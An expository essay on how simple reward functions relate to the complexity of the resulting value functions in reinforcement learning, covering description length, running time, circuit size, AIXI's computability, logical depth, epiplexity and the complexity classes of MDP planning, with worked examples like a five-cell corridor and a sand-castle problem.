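# Short to Describe, Costly to Compute: Value Functions That Follow from Simple Rewards

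## Rewards, value functions and the meanings of "complex"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function gives each state of the world a number for how good it is at that moment. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onward. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. In chess, the reward can be as simple as 1 for delivering checkmate and 0 otherwise, while the value of a position depends on all the play that could follow from it.

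The reward and the rules of the environment together determine the value of every state. A simple reward therefore has a simple value function in one exact sense of "simple", but in other senses this can be wrong by an exponential margin.

These senses are easily mixed up, as an exchange on an internet forum shows. In *Goals and short descriptions* (July 2020), Michele Campolo suggested that a short description is a sign of goal-directed behavior. For example, an agent might be trained to leave a maze, with a reward of 1 at the exit and the same small penalty everywhere else. "Find the exit" describes its behavior in a maze of any size, whereas a table listing an action for every square grows with the maze.

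A commenter was puzzled by this and asked which of three sizes should count as the complexity of an imaginary chess agent. The agent is modeled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The test for checkmate takes 100 bytes of machine code, the program that trains the agent takes 50,000 bytes, and the trained neural network takes a billion. (These sizes are illustrative, not measurements of AlphaZero.) The commenter guessed that Campolo would say 50,000, because a single program of about that length could spend a year on self-play, produce the network and then run it, and description length doesn't include running time. The commenter had been worried about the algorithm that runs while the agent chooses its moves.

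Campolo had already pointed to an even shorter agent, which searches the whole tree of possible games for a winning line. Its program stays the same length on a larger board, but on a real chessboard the search would never finish, which is roughly the commenter's point.

### From reward to value

The standard setting for these questions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an environment model, a reward function, and a rule for how much future rewards count. The environment model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

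The rule about the future has two common forms. A horizon H stops the process after H steps. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) uses the discounted form, and much of the theory uses the horizon.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The optimal value function, V*, gives the expected total reward from each state if the agent acts optimally from there on. The action-value function, Q*, gives the expected total for taking a particular action first and acting optimally afterwards. An MDP can have several optimal policies, but as *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) notes, they all share the same V*, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over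 the available actions. An agent that has Q* can pick the action with the highest value, whereas one that has only V* also needs a model of the environment to work out where each action leads.

The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, under the action that makes that average largest. Some papers, including *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023), define the reward on state-action pairs instead. The reward term then moves inside the maximum, and little else changes.

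### A corridor and a sand castle

For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It can step left or right, and stepping into the wall at cell 1 leaves it where it is. Cell 5 has a reward of 1 and ends the episode; the other cells have a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Backward induction finds the values by starting from the end. When no steps remain, there is no reward left to collect, so every value is zero. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets up the finite-horizon case the same way. Applying the Bellman equation to this row of zeros gives the values when the agent can collect the reward of one state. Applying it to the new row gives the values for two successive states, and so on.

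| States the agent may still visit, counting the present one | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, an agent in cell 4 can go right to a cell worth 1 or left to a cell worth 0, so cell 4 gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The values stop changing after the fifth row, however many more steps the agent has, so that row gives V*. The action values follow from V*. From cell 3, going right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and going left is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561.

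A single nonzero number in the reward produces a different value in every cell. The formula V*(k) = 0.9^(5−k) gives the value of each cell k. In a corridor of a million cells, the table of values would have a million entries, but only the 5 in the formula would change.

The optimal policy here is even simpler, because the agent goes right in every cell. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the complexity of representing V* as separate from the complexity of the optimal policy. An agent can be easy to imitate even when its value function is hard to write down.

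The corridor is an unusually easy case because its formula is easy to see. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, has a slightly messier example. An agent on a beach wants a sand castle. It can try to build one straight away, which works with probability 1/4, or it can first try to dig a moat, which works with probability 1/2. With a moat, building succeeds with probability 1/2, but a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. There are four states, because the moat and the castle can each be present or absent.

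Suppose the finished castle gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ stays at 0.9. Solving the Bellman equation then gives a value of about 0.69 for the bare beach and 0.78 for a beach with a moat. On the bare beach, building at once is worth 0.69 and digging a moat first is worth 0.66, so the agent should build at once. The calculation takes a few lines, but even with only four states, the answer is hard to guess from the rules.

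### Models that are much smaller than their state spaces

Most interesting problems have far too many states to list. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, where each action tosses one coin. That sentence describes the whole problem, but the problem has 2^10 = 1,024 states. Writing out its environment model in full requires a probability for every action and every pair of states, or 10 × 2^20 numbers, which is more than ten million.

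A succinct model describes each state by n true-or-false variables and gives the environment model and the reward as small circuits or rules over those variables, instead of listing every state. With n variables there are 2^n states, so 300 variables give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, though the circuits may fit on a few pages.

This matters for any statement about difficulty because computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. An algorithm that visits every state a few times counts as fast if the input is a full list of states, but takes exponential time if the input is a succinct model. Liberatore remarks that the listed version seems easy only because its input has been artificially enlarged. In the corridor, for example, backward induction goes through the cells one by one, but even with a million cells, a cell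 number takes only 20 bits to write down.

### Three measures of complexity

The answer of 50,000 bytes is a description length. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. Changing the language changes K by no more than a constant. The definition doesn't limit how long the program runs, so V* always has a short description when the reward and the environment model do, because a program can contain both and solve the Bellman equation by brute force.

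The second measure, running time, is the number of steps a program takes to find V*(s) for one state, as a function of the length of its input, which consists of the succinct model and the state. The program that searches the full chess tree is short but does badly on this measure.

Circuit size applies instead when someone has had unlimited time to prepare and now wants quick answers at every state. A circuit is a network of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT) that takes the n variables of a state as input and outputs the state's value, and its size is the number of gates. The billion-byte network in the forum example corresponds to such a circuit, except that it only approximates the true values. A circuit that encodes the whole table of values needs on the order of 2^n gates for each bit of output, so the question is whether a much smaller one exists.

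Circuits also have a depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and restricting it can greatly increase the number of gates a function requires. Zhu and colleagues use the example of the parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. It can be computed by reading the string once and keeping track of one bit. But circuits of a fixed depth need exponentially many gates to compute it, even if each gate can take any number of inputs. Neural networks with a fixed number of layers have a related limit. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), they cannot perform some computations that run in a reasonable number of steps, provided that a widely held assumption in complexity theory is correct.

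A fast algorithm always yields small circuits, because a circuit can carry out the algorithm's steps, but a small circuit does not guarantee a fast algorithm, since finding the circuit may take far longer than using it. Liberatore's extreme example is the question of whether a given program ever halts, which has a one-bit answer that no algorithm can find for every program. So a proof that V* is hard to compute does not by itself show that its values are hard to store.

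Some measures of complexity also fall between description length and circuit size. *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, addresses a similar problem with a physical system that evolves by simple fixed rules. The system's state after t steps can be described as "run the rules for t steps", so its description length grows only with the logarithm of t, which seemed far too small to stand in for entropy. One repair the paper proposes is to count only programs that finish quickly, or to count the gates in the smallest shallow circuit that outputs the state. The same repair could apply to value functions, because "solve the Bellman equation" is a short instruction of the same kind.

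### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the time or memory they require. These classes contain yes-or-no questions, so finding a value becomes the question "Is V*(s) at least θ?" for some threshold θ. Repeating the question with different thresholds narrows down the value.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm the answer in polynomial time. Littman and colleagues describe this as guessing the answer and then checking it. coNP contains the problems where every "no" has a short certificate. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory. EXPTIME, also called EXP, allows exponential time,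 up to 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, because a problem that is quick to solve needs no certificate. NP and coNP lie inside PSPACE, because a machine can try every possible certificate while reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, because a machine with limited memory has only exponentially many configurations and must loop forever if it repeats one. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one of these classes must be strictly larger than a class listed inside it. Nobody has proved which one, and the best-known open case is whether P equals NP.

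A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Planning in succinct models is complete for PSPACE or EXPTIME, depending on how many steps the plan may take. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

### What someone might want from a value function

Which measure matters depends on what someone wants to do with V*. One aim is to approximate V*(s) for whatever state comes up, with limited time and memory. People train value networks to do this.

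Another aim is to check a value that someone else has supplied, ideally with much less computation than finding it would take. This is easy in the corridor, where it only requires putting the five numbers into the Bellman equation and seeing whether both sides agree in every cell. With 300 variables, the same test would involve 2^300 equations, and a faster check would need some kind of certificate.

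The third aim is to predict what an agent will prefer, given its reward and its environment. This may not require the values themselves, since the order of the options is enough to tell which one an optimal agent will take. But small errors in the estimated values can change that order. On the beach, building at once is better than digging first by about 0.03, so underestimating the value of building at once by 0.02 and overestimating the value of digging first by 0.02 would predict the wrong action.

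## Proofs about description length

One program that solves every finite MDP is enough to prove that V* has a short description whenever the reward and the environment model do.

### One solver for every problem

The solver takes an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The rewards, probabilities and discount factor are all rational numbers, so the solver can calculate with them exactly. It goes through the policies that assign one fixed action to each state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| such policies, or 32 in the five-cell corridor. With the policy fixed, the Bellman equation has no maximum and becomes a system of linear equations, one per state, which the solver solves exactly. It then substitutes the solution into the full Bellman equation, which includes the maximum. If both sides agree in every state, it prints the solution and stops.

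The solver always stops, because every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy of this kind. The values it prints are correct, because only V* satisfies the Bellman equation. Suppose two value functions both satisfied it, and let d be the largest gap between them at any state. The equation multiplies future values by γ, so the right-hand sides can differ by at most γd. At one state the left-hand sides differ by d, so d is at most γd. Since γ is less than 1, d must be zero.

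Now join the solver to the shortest programs that print R, P and γ. The combined program prints V*, so

K(V*) ≤ K(R) + K(P) + K(γ) + O(1)

The O(1) term is a constant that is the same for every MDP, and most of it is the length of the solver. Each of the joined programs must mark its own end so that the computer can find the start of the next one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its definition of K. It also gives the general rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, so applying a function f to x adds at most the length of a program for f, plus a constant. In this proof f is the solver. If the problem has a horizon H instead of a discount factor γ, the solver can use backward induction, and K(H) replaces K(γ).

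The bound can be very loose. If the reward is 1 in every state and γ is 0.9, every state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, no matter how complex the environment is. K(P) could then be millions of bits long even though V* can be described in one line.

The bound also rules out most tables of numbers as value functions of simple rewards. Fewer than 2^101 programs are 100 bits or shorter, so for a given model and discount factor, fewer than 2^101 value functions can come from rewards with descriptions that short. Liberatore's ten-coin problem has 1,024 states, so zeros and ones alone can fill a table of that size in 2^1,024 ways, and almost none of these tables is the value function of such a reward.

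### Recovering the reward from the values

If the reward depends only on the state, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward back:

R(s) = V*(s) − γ · max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)

In the corridor, the reward of cell 3 is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. Cell 5 ends the episode, so there is nothing to subtract and its reward is 1.

Short programs can therefore convert R into V* and V* into R, given the model P and the discount factor γ. The shortest descriptions of R and V* then differ in length by at most a constant: K(V* | P, γ) = K(R | P, γ) + O(1). The bar means that the program receives P and γ as inputs, which don't count toward its length.

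The formula works for any table of numbers. If someone filled in a value for each state at random and calculated R from the result, the random table would be the optimal value function for that R, since it would be the only table that satisfies the Bellman equation. So every environment has value functions without any pattern, but their rewards are just as patternless once the model is known.

This also means that a complicated reward is always reflected in V*, even if the agent's behavior looks simple. An agent might have all the wants of an ordinary person and one far stronger wish, to fill the universe with a single substance. If it became powerful enough to do so, its behavior might not show its other wants at all. They would still be present in V* as small differences between values, because the formula recovers the whole reward.

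Recovering the reward from the values can take far less computation than finding the values from the reward. Recovering the reward takes one Bellman step per state. In the ten-coin problem, a toss either changes one coin or leaves the state as it was, so the reward of a state depends on only eleven values, its own and those of its ten neighbors. With 300 coins, it would depend on 301 values out of 2^300. Computing the values from the reward can take exponential time, since the value of a state may depend on rewards many steps away.

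As Finzi and colleagues point out, a function and its inverse have the same description length K up to a constant, because a program can invert any function by trying every input. This is no longer true with a time limit, since a short, fast program for a function doesn't guarantee one for its inverse.

### Rewards that depend on the action

V* is not enough to recover the reward when the reward depends on the action as well as the state. For example, suppose there is only one state, with γ = 0.9 and two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0.3. An optimal agent always takes the first action, so V* is 10, and it would still be 10 if the second reward were −5.

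If a thousand states each have a bad action with its own randomly chosen penalty, the reward contains a thousand random numbers. V* could still be the same number in every state. The bound on K(V*) still holds in this case, but the reverse bound fails.

Q* makes up for the missing information:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

In the one-state example, the second action has a Q* of 0.3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3 in the original problem and −5 + 9 = 4 in the altered one. Subtracting 9 from either value gives the reward. So for rewards of this kind, Q* carries the same information as R, given the model.

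### Problems with many solutions

An example similar to the solver came up in an online debate about whether simple goals lead to simple outcomes. One participant claimed that no simple problem has a complex solution, because any specification of a problem also specifies its solution. Another replied that "find a root of sin x" is a simple problem with many complex solutions. The roots are the integer multiples of π, and multiplying π by a random million-digit integer gives a root that takes more than three million bits to describe.

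The first participant then weakened the claim to say that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions, because a program can try the candidates in a fixed order and print the first one that works. The participants also discussed the four-color theorem, which has a short statement but only long and complicated known proofs. It still has a proof that is simple in the sense of K, because a short program could list all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first valid one, though knowing this doesn't help a mathematician who needs a proof.

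The original claim holds for value functions because V* is unique, but it fails for policies. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, and with 1,024 states and two actions there are 2^1,024 policies. "Always take the first action" has a short description, but most of the others take about 1,024 bits to describe. So even someone with the exact reward, the exact model and unlimited computing power couldn't predict how an agent will break ties.

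Chance can also make outcomes long to describe. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits, whatever the goal of the person tossing. The tosses don't add this length to the description of V*, because V* is an average over them, not a record of them.

### The constant and the real world

The constant in the bound depends on the programming language. For any one value function, however complicated, someone could design a language with a one-bit command that prints it. The bound is therefore most informative about families of problems that grow while the constant stays fixed, such as corridors of increasing length or chess on larger and larger boards. For a single small problem, the solver may be longer than the rest of the description.

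There is also no matching way to prove that a particular value function has no short description. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that every formal system of proof has a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any specific x. On typical machines, L is no more than a few thousand bits. So although almost all large tables have long descriptions, nobody can prove that a specific table's shortest description is at least a million bits long.

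K(P) is another weak point, because it is small for a board game but large for the real world. The forum post *Complexity and Intelligence* explains that a program could print the whole history of the universe from the laws of physics alone, while a program that prints only the Earth also has to specify where the Earth is, which takes a lot of information in a large universe. An agent on Earth needs even more information, because its model must also include the details of its surroundings. Its reward might be one sentence long, and the bound would still allow a very complicated V*.

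Adding K(R) and K(P) can also count some information twice. "One point for every living panda" is a short description of a reward only if a way of recognizing pandas is already available. If the environment model includes one, the reward's description can refer to it, and a joint description of the reward and the environment is shorter than the two separate descriptions combined. The solver can use a joint description, so K(V*) ≤ K(R, P, γ) + O(1) is the tighter bound.

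### AIXI, an agent with a definition but no program

The bound assumes that some program can print the environment model. AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is defined without this assumption. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers a class of environments that includes every one a program can simulate. It gives more weight to the simpler ones and takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. AIXI can be defined in a few lines of mathematics, but Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no program can compute its choices.

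Their proof assumes that such a program exists. An environment could then run the program and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first departure onward. A program can simulate this environment, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w from the start. In this environment AIXI receives only zeros and learns to expect more of them, until the value it expects falls below w. But a departure would bring the full reward here, so its value in AIXI's weighted average must be at least w. AIXI would then be passing over a better action, which contradicts its definition.

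The weights depend on the choice of universal computer, and for at least some choices AIXI's value function can't be computed either. A program that computed the value function could be used to build one that chooses nearly optimal actions, and Leike and Hutter show that for these choices no program can choose nearly optimal actions.

This doesn't contradict the bound on K(V*), because K is the length of the shortest program that prints an object in full and then halts. AIXI's mixture of environments has a short definition but no such program, so K(P) is not finite.

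The trouble comes from AIXI's uncertainty about the environment. Leike and Hutter prove that if an agent knows its environment, and programs can compute both the environment and the discounting, then its value function is computable, even if the future is infinite. This is because distant rewards hardly count. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled between 0 and 1, ignoring everything more than 51 steps ahead changes a value by less than 0.005.

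Leike and Hutter also ask whether AIXI can at least be approximated. They call a function limit computable if a program can produce successive answers that approach the true value, even though there may be no way to tell how close they are. Whether AIXI's value function is limit computable depends on a detail of its definition. Hutter's original version, with an infinite future, counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1, after which the world ends, or a tiny reward in a world that continues. Under the original definition, the tiny reward has the higher value. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward the agent receives, so the reward of 1 has the higher value. Their version is limit computable, unlike the original, although the two formulas are about equally long.

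Even with the better definition, finding the exact best action is harder than approximating the values. If two actions seem equally good, more computation might still show that one is better, and the program can't determine when to stop. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also identifies such ties as an obstacle to computing AIXI in the limit. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter prove that this version of AIXI is limit computable.

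### Adding running time to description length

Several measures combine the length of a program with the time it takes. The best known is Kt, introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the definition:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |M| + ⌈log t⌉, over all programs M that output x in t steps

Here |M| is the length of the program in bits, the logarithm is to base 2, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithm makes sense if someone is searching for x by trying programs blindly, because one more bit of length doubles the number of candidates, which lengthens the search as much as doubling each candidate's running time would.

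But it also means that intractability adds little to Kt. Running for 2^n steps adds only n bits to a program's Kt. With 300 variables, that is 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, yet a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^54 times the age of the universe to finish.

Most of this small addition has nothing to do with planning. A table with 2^n entries takes at least 2^n steps to print, however simple it is, so even the table of a reward that is 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere adds n bits. Solving an MDP from a full list of its states takes time polynomial in the length of the list, or about 2^(kn) steps for some small number k, which raises the addition from about n bits to about kn bits.

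Another approach sets a time limit in advance. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (Mondol, 2021) defines the time-bounded complexity K^t(x) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(|x|) steps, where |x| is the length of x. For a complete value table, this is not much stricter than Kt, because the table is exponentially long and a limit polynomial in its length leaves enough time to solve the whole MDP.

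Applying these measures to a single value doesn't help either. If V*(s) has 32 binary digits, a program slightly longer than 32 bits can contain the number and print it immediately. The difficulty is producing the right number for whichever state comes up.

A time limit on each query does capture this. Suppose a program receives a state and must return its value within n^3 steps, or 27 million for 300 variables. The universal solver is far too slow, so a short program now has to use a shortcut, like the formula 0.9^(5−k) in the corridor. If there isn't one, the program may have to contain a large part of the table of 2^300 values. The shortest program that meets the limit could therefore be anything from a few lines to about as long as the table.

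The measure KT similarly adds the length of a program to the time the program needs to produce any single bit of x on request, but without taking the logarithm of the time. A solver that needs 2^300 steps per answer therefore adds 2^300 to KT, compared with 300 to Kt. Limiting the time for each query also brings description length close to circuit size, since a circuit contains both the stored information and the steps that use it.

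### Logical depth

Logical depth, a measure proposed by the physicist Charles Bennett, is a running time instead of a length. Mondol uses it to study the worth of works of art, on the idea that a valuable object is one that takes a lot of work to make. The depth of x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one:

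depth_s(x) = the minimum of time(p), over all programs p that output x with |p| ≤ K(x) + s

A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million random bits are also shallow, because their shortest program more or less contains them and copies them out. A deep object has a short description, but every program close to that length takes a long time to produce it.

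A hard game seems a natural candidate for having a deep value function. The game's rules are short, but every known way of finding the values from them takes a great deal of computation. The corridor's value function is shallow because it can be computed quickly from a short formula.

Bennett's slow-growth law states that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. Otherwise the process and its shallow input would together make a short, fast program for the deep object. So if a game has shallow rules and a deep value function, no fast procedure can compute the values from the rules.

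Depth is harder to prove for a particular object, such as a real game, than it is to define. Mondol considers a painter who claims that a program p produces a work in exponential time and that no shorter program is more efficient. To check this, a skeptic would have to run all the shorter programs for the full time, and their number is exponential in the length of p. A more powerful helper could run them and pass on the outputs, but that record could be exponentially long. Mondol leaves open whether a skeptic with only polynomial time could be convinced.

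### Epiplexity

The output of a pseudorandom generator, a short and fast program that stretches a small random seed into a long string, scores low on all these measures. But someone who doesn't know the seed can find no pattern in the string with any feasible amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and split it into a random part and a structural part. They call the structural part epiplexity.

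The definition starts with a time limit T and a source of data X. It considers every program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and can also generate samples, within the limit. A program P of length |P| allows someone to encode the data in an average of

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

bits, where E stands for the average over the data. The first term is the cost of the program. The second is the cost of whatever the program fails to predict. Let P* be the program that makes the total smallest. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the remaining cost, E[log 1/P*(X)].

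Random bits have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every string, and no program predicts the bits better. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator also has time-bounded entropy nearly equal to its length and epiplexity close to a constant. A simple repeating pattern has low entropy and low epiplexity. Data has high epiplexity only if a longer program can predict it better.

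Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their quick method uses the loss curve, which shows how many bits the network uses to encode each new token (piece of data) as training goes on. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per token to 0.4 over a million tokens and then stays there. The area is ½ × 0.6 × 1,000,000, or 300,000 bits. If the loss never falls, or falls to its final level almost at once, the area is close to zero.

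This method is only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions at each step. This produces an actual code for the student, but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The heuristic's estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

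### Experiments with cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight combinations of states, so a rule is a list of eight bits, and there are 256 rules.

The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers used three rules and measured the information in 100 million tokens of output for each:

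| Rule | Behavior of the automaton | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Loss quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | No progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Loss falls slowly | Medium | High |

The three generating programs differ by at most eight bits, so K hardly distinguishes them, even though what a network can learn from their output differs greatly.

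A further experiment with rule 54 more closely resembles the choice between search and stored values. The networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some predicted it directly, while others made 16 predictions of four steps each, writing out the intermediate rows. The direct networks did better when computing power was scarce, and their epiplexity at first rose as they received more of it. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these networks learned about moving patterns in the automaton and their collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

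Breaking the problem into 2, 4 or 8 predictions was no better than predicting the result directly. Presumably each prediction still covered too many steps for the simple rule to justify writing out the intermediate rows.

Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on records of chess games. Some networks saw the moves first and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order had higher epiplexity when the networks had enough computing power. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks that had learned from the second order were also significantly better at predicting how the chess program Stockfish would rate a position on a nine-level scale. The two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles. This experiment is the closest to value functions because Stockfish's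 ratings estimate how good a position is, but the ratings are not V*.

### Where the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from

According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and AlphaZero's training method fits in a short program, yet the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. Running a fixed program can't increase Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, so the network seems to have learned almost nothing.

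They answer that the computation itself creates the information, for observers with limited computing power. Someone with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the network, since a short program that searches every possible game plays perfectly. Someone who can't run that search needs other knowledge, such as what the pieces are worth in different positions, and the network has to store it.

This answer depends on the time limit. Epiplexity sets a single limit that covers both training a network and using it. If the limit is high enough to repeat all of AlphaZero's self-play, the short training program qualifies, and the network's outputs have low epiplexity. They can have high epiplexity only for observers who don't have enough time to repeat the training. A person who downloads the finished network is in a different position, because they only need enough time to use it.

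The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much a network has learned. Finzi and colleagues warn that counting the stored weights can greatly overestimate the information in them. They don't report an estimate for AlphaZero.

Epiplexity could apply directly to value functions. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version for predicting one thing from another, which would fit predicting V*(s) from s. Their experiments don't include a dataset of exact optimal values, so they don't show how much structure such values contain. Even if they did, a high estimate wouldn't prove that every fast program for V* is long, because training might have missed a shorter one. The theory guarantees much less than the experiments suggest. Assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data sources with n bits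 have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. For 300 bits, log n is about 8.

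## Proofs about running time

The universal solver finds every value of a finite MDP, but it may have to try |A|^|S| policies first. Much faster methods exist for some problems, while for others computer scientists have proved that no fast method exists. The proofs concern the threshold question: is V*(s) at least θ? Its difficulty depends on how the problem is written down, what the agent can see and how long it acts:

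| How the problem is written | What the agent sees | How long it acts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state listed | The state | Forever, with a discount | P-complete |
| Succinct model | The state | Polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Succinct model | The state | No limit | EXPTIME-complete |
| Every state listed | Nothing | Polynomially many steps | NP-complete |
| Every state listed | Partial clues | Polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete |
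| Every state listed | Partial clues | Forever, with a discount | Undecidable |

### Problems with every state listed

If the input lists every state, linear programming answers the question in polynomial time. Linear programming finds the smallest value of a sum whose terms must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The Bellman equation supplies one inequality for each state and action:

V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

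V* satisfies all of these inequalities, and any other table that satisfies them is at least as large as V* in every state. The table with the smallest total is therefore V*. The five-cell corridor, for example, gives nine inequalities with five unknowns.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes this method as well known but less often used than value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Value iteration can be very slow when the discount factor γ is close to 1. For example, a discount factor of 1 − 2^−50 takes only about 50 bits to write down, but rewards a quadrillion steps away still matter.

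In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that the problem is also P-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in P, and using many processors at once would most likely do little to speed it up. If each action has only one possible outcome, however, parallel computers can solve the problem very quickly, so this part of the difficulty comes from chance.

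Asking whether some policy is worth *exactly* v is a small change to the question, but it can make even a listed problem hard. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that this question is NP-complete, using the problem of finding a route that visits every town on a map once. Each town's reward is a different power of a number B that is larger than the number of towns, so each digit of the total reward in base B counts the visits to one town. A total of 111…1 means that the agent visited every town once. Asking for *at least* this total is much easier, because the agent can keep returning to towns with large rewards.

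Another change is to give the agent a fixed number of steps, H, and no discount. Backward induction takes H rounds, but an H of one billion takes only 30 bits to write, so the number of rounds can be exponential in the length of the input. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that finding an optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete in this case, which answered a question open since 1987. The best action can depend on the exact number of steps left, even when that number is huge.

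Discounting removes most of this difficulty. *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log(H)*, a 1990 paper by Paul Tseng, gives a method for approximating the values in time that grows only with the number of digits in H, as long as γ is well below 1. In the corridor, for example, the values stopped changing after five rounds, so a horizon of a billion gives the same table as a horizon of five.

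### Succinct models

Listing the states of a succinct model takes exponential time, and linear programming then takes time polynomial in the length of the list, so the threshold question is in EXPTIME. *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proves that the question is EXPTIME-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if plans are limited to polynomially many steps. Littman also showed that several common ways of writing succinct models are interchangeable, so the result doesn't depend on which one is used.

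With a short horizon, a recursive search needs little memory. To find the value of a state with k steps left, the program goes through the actions and possible next states one at a time. It computes the value of each next state with k − 1 steps left, adds it to a running total and reuses the memory. Only k running totals are in use at once, but each additional step multiplies the running time. Campolo's short chess program would search the whole game tree this way.

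Littman asks whether an agent can reach a goal with at least a given probability, which corresponds to a reward of 1 at the goal and no discount. Littman and colleagues point out that an equivalent discounted problem may need a γ exponentially close to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward 300 steps away counts for less than a trillionth of an immediate one. A solver that tolerates small errors can then ignore distant rewards and use only polynomial memory.

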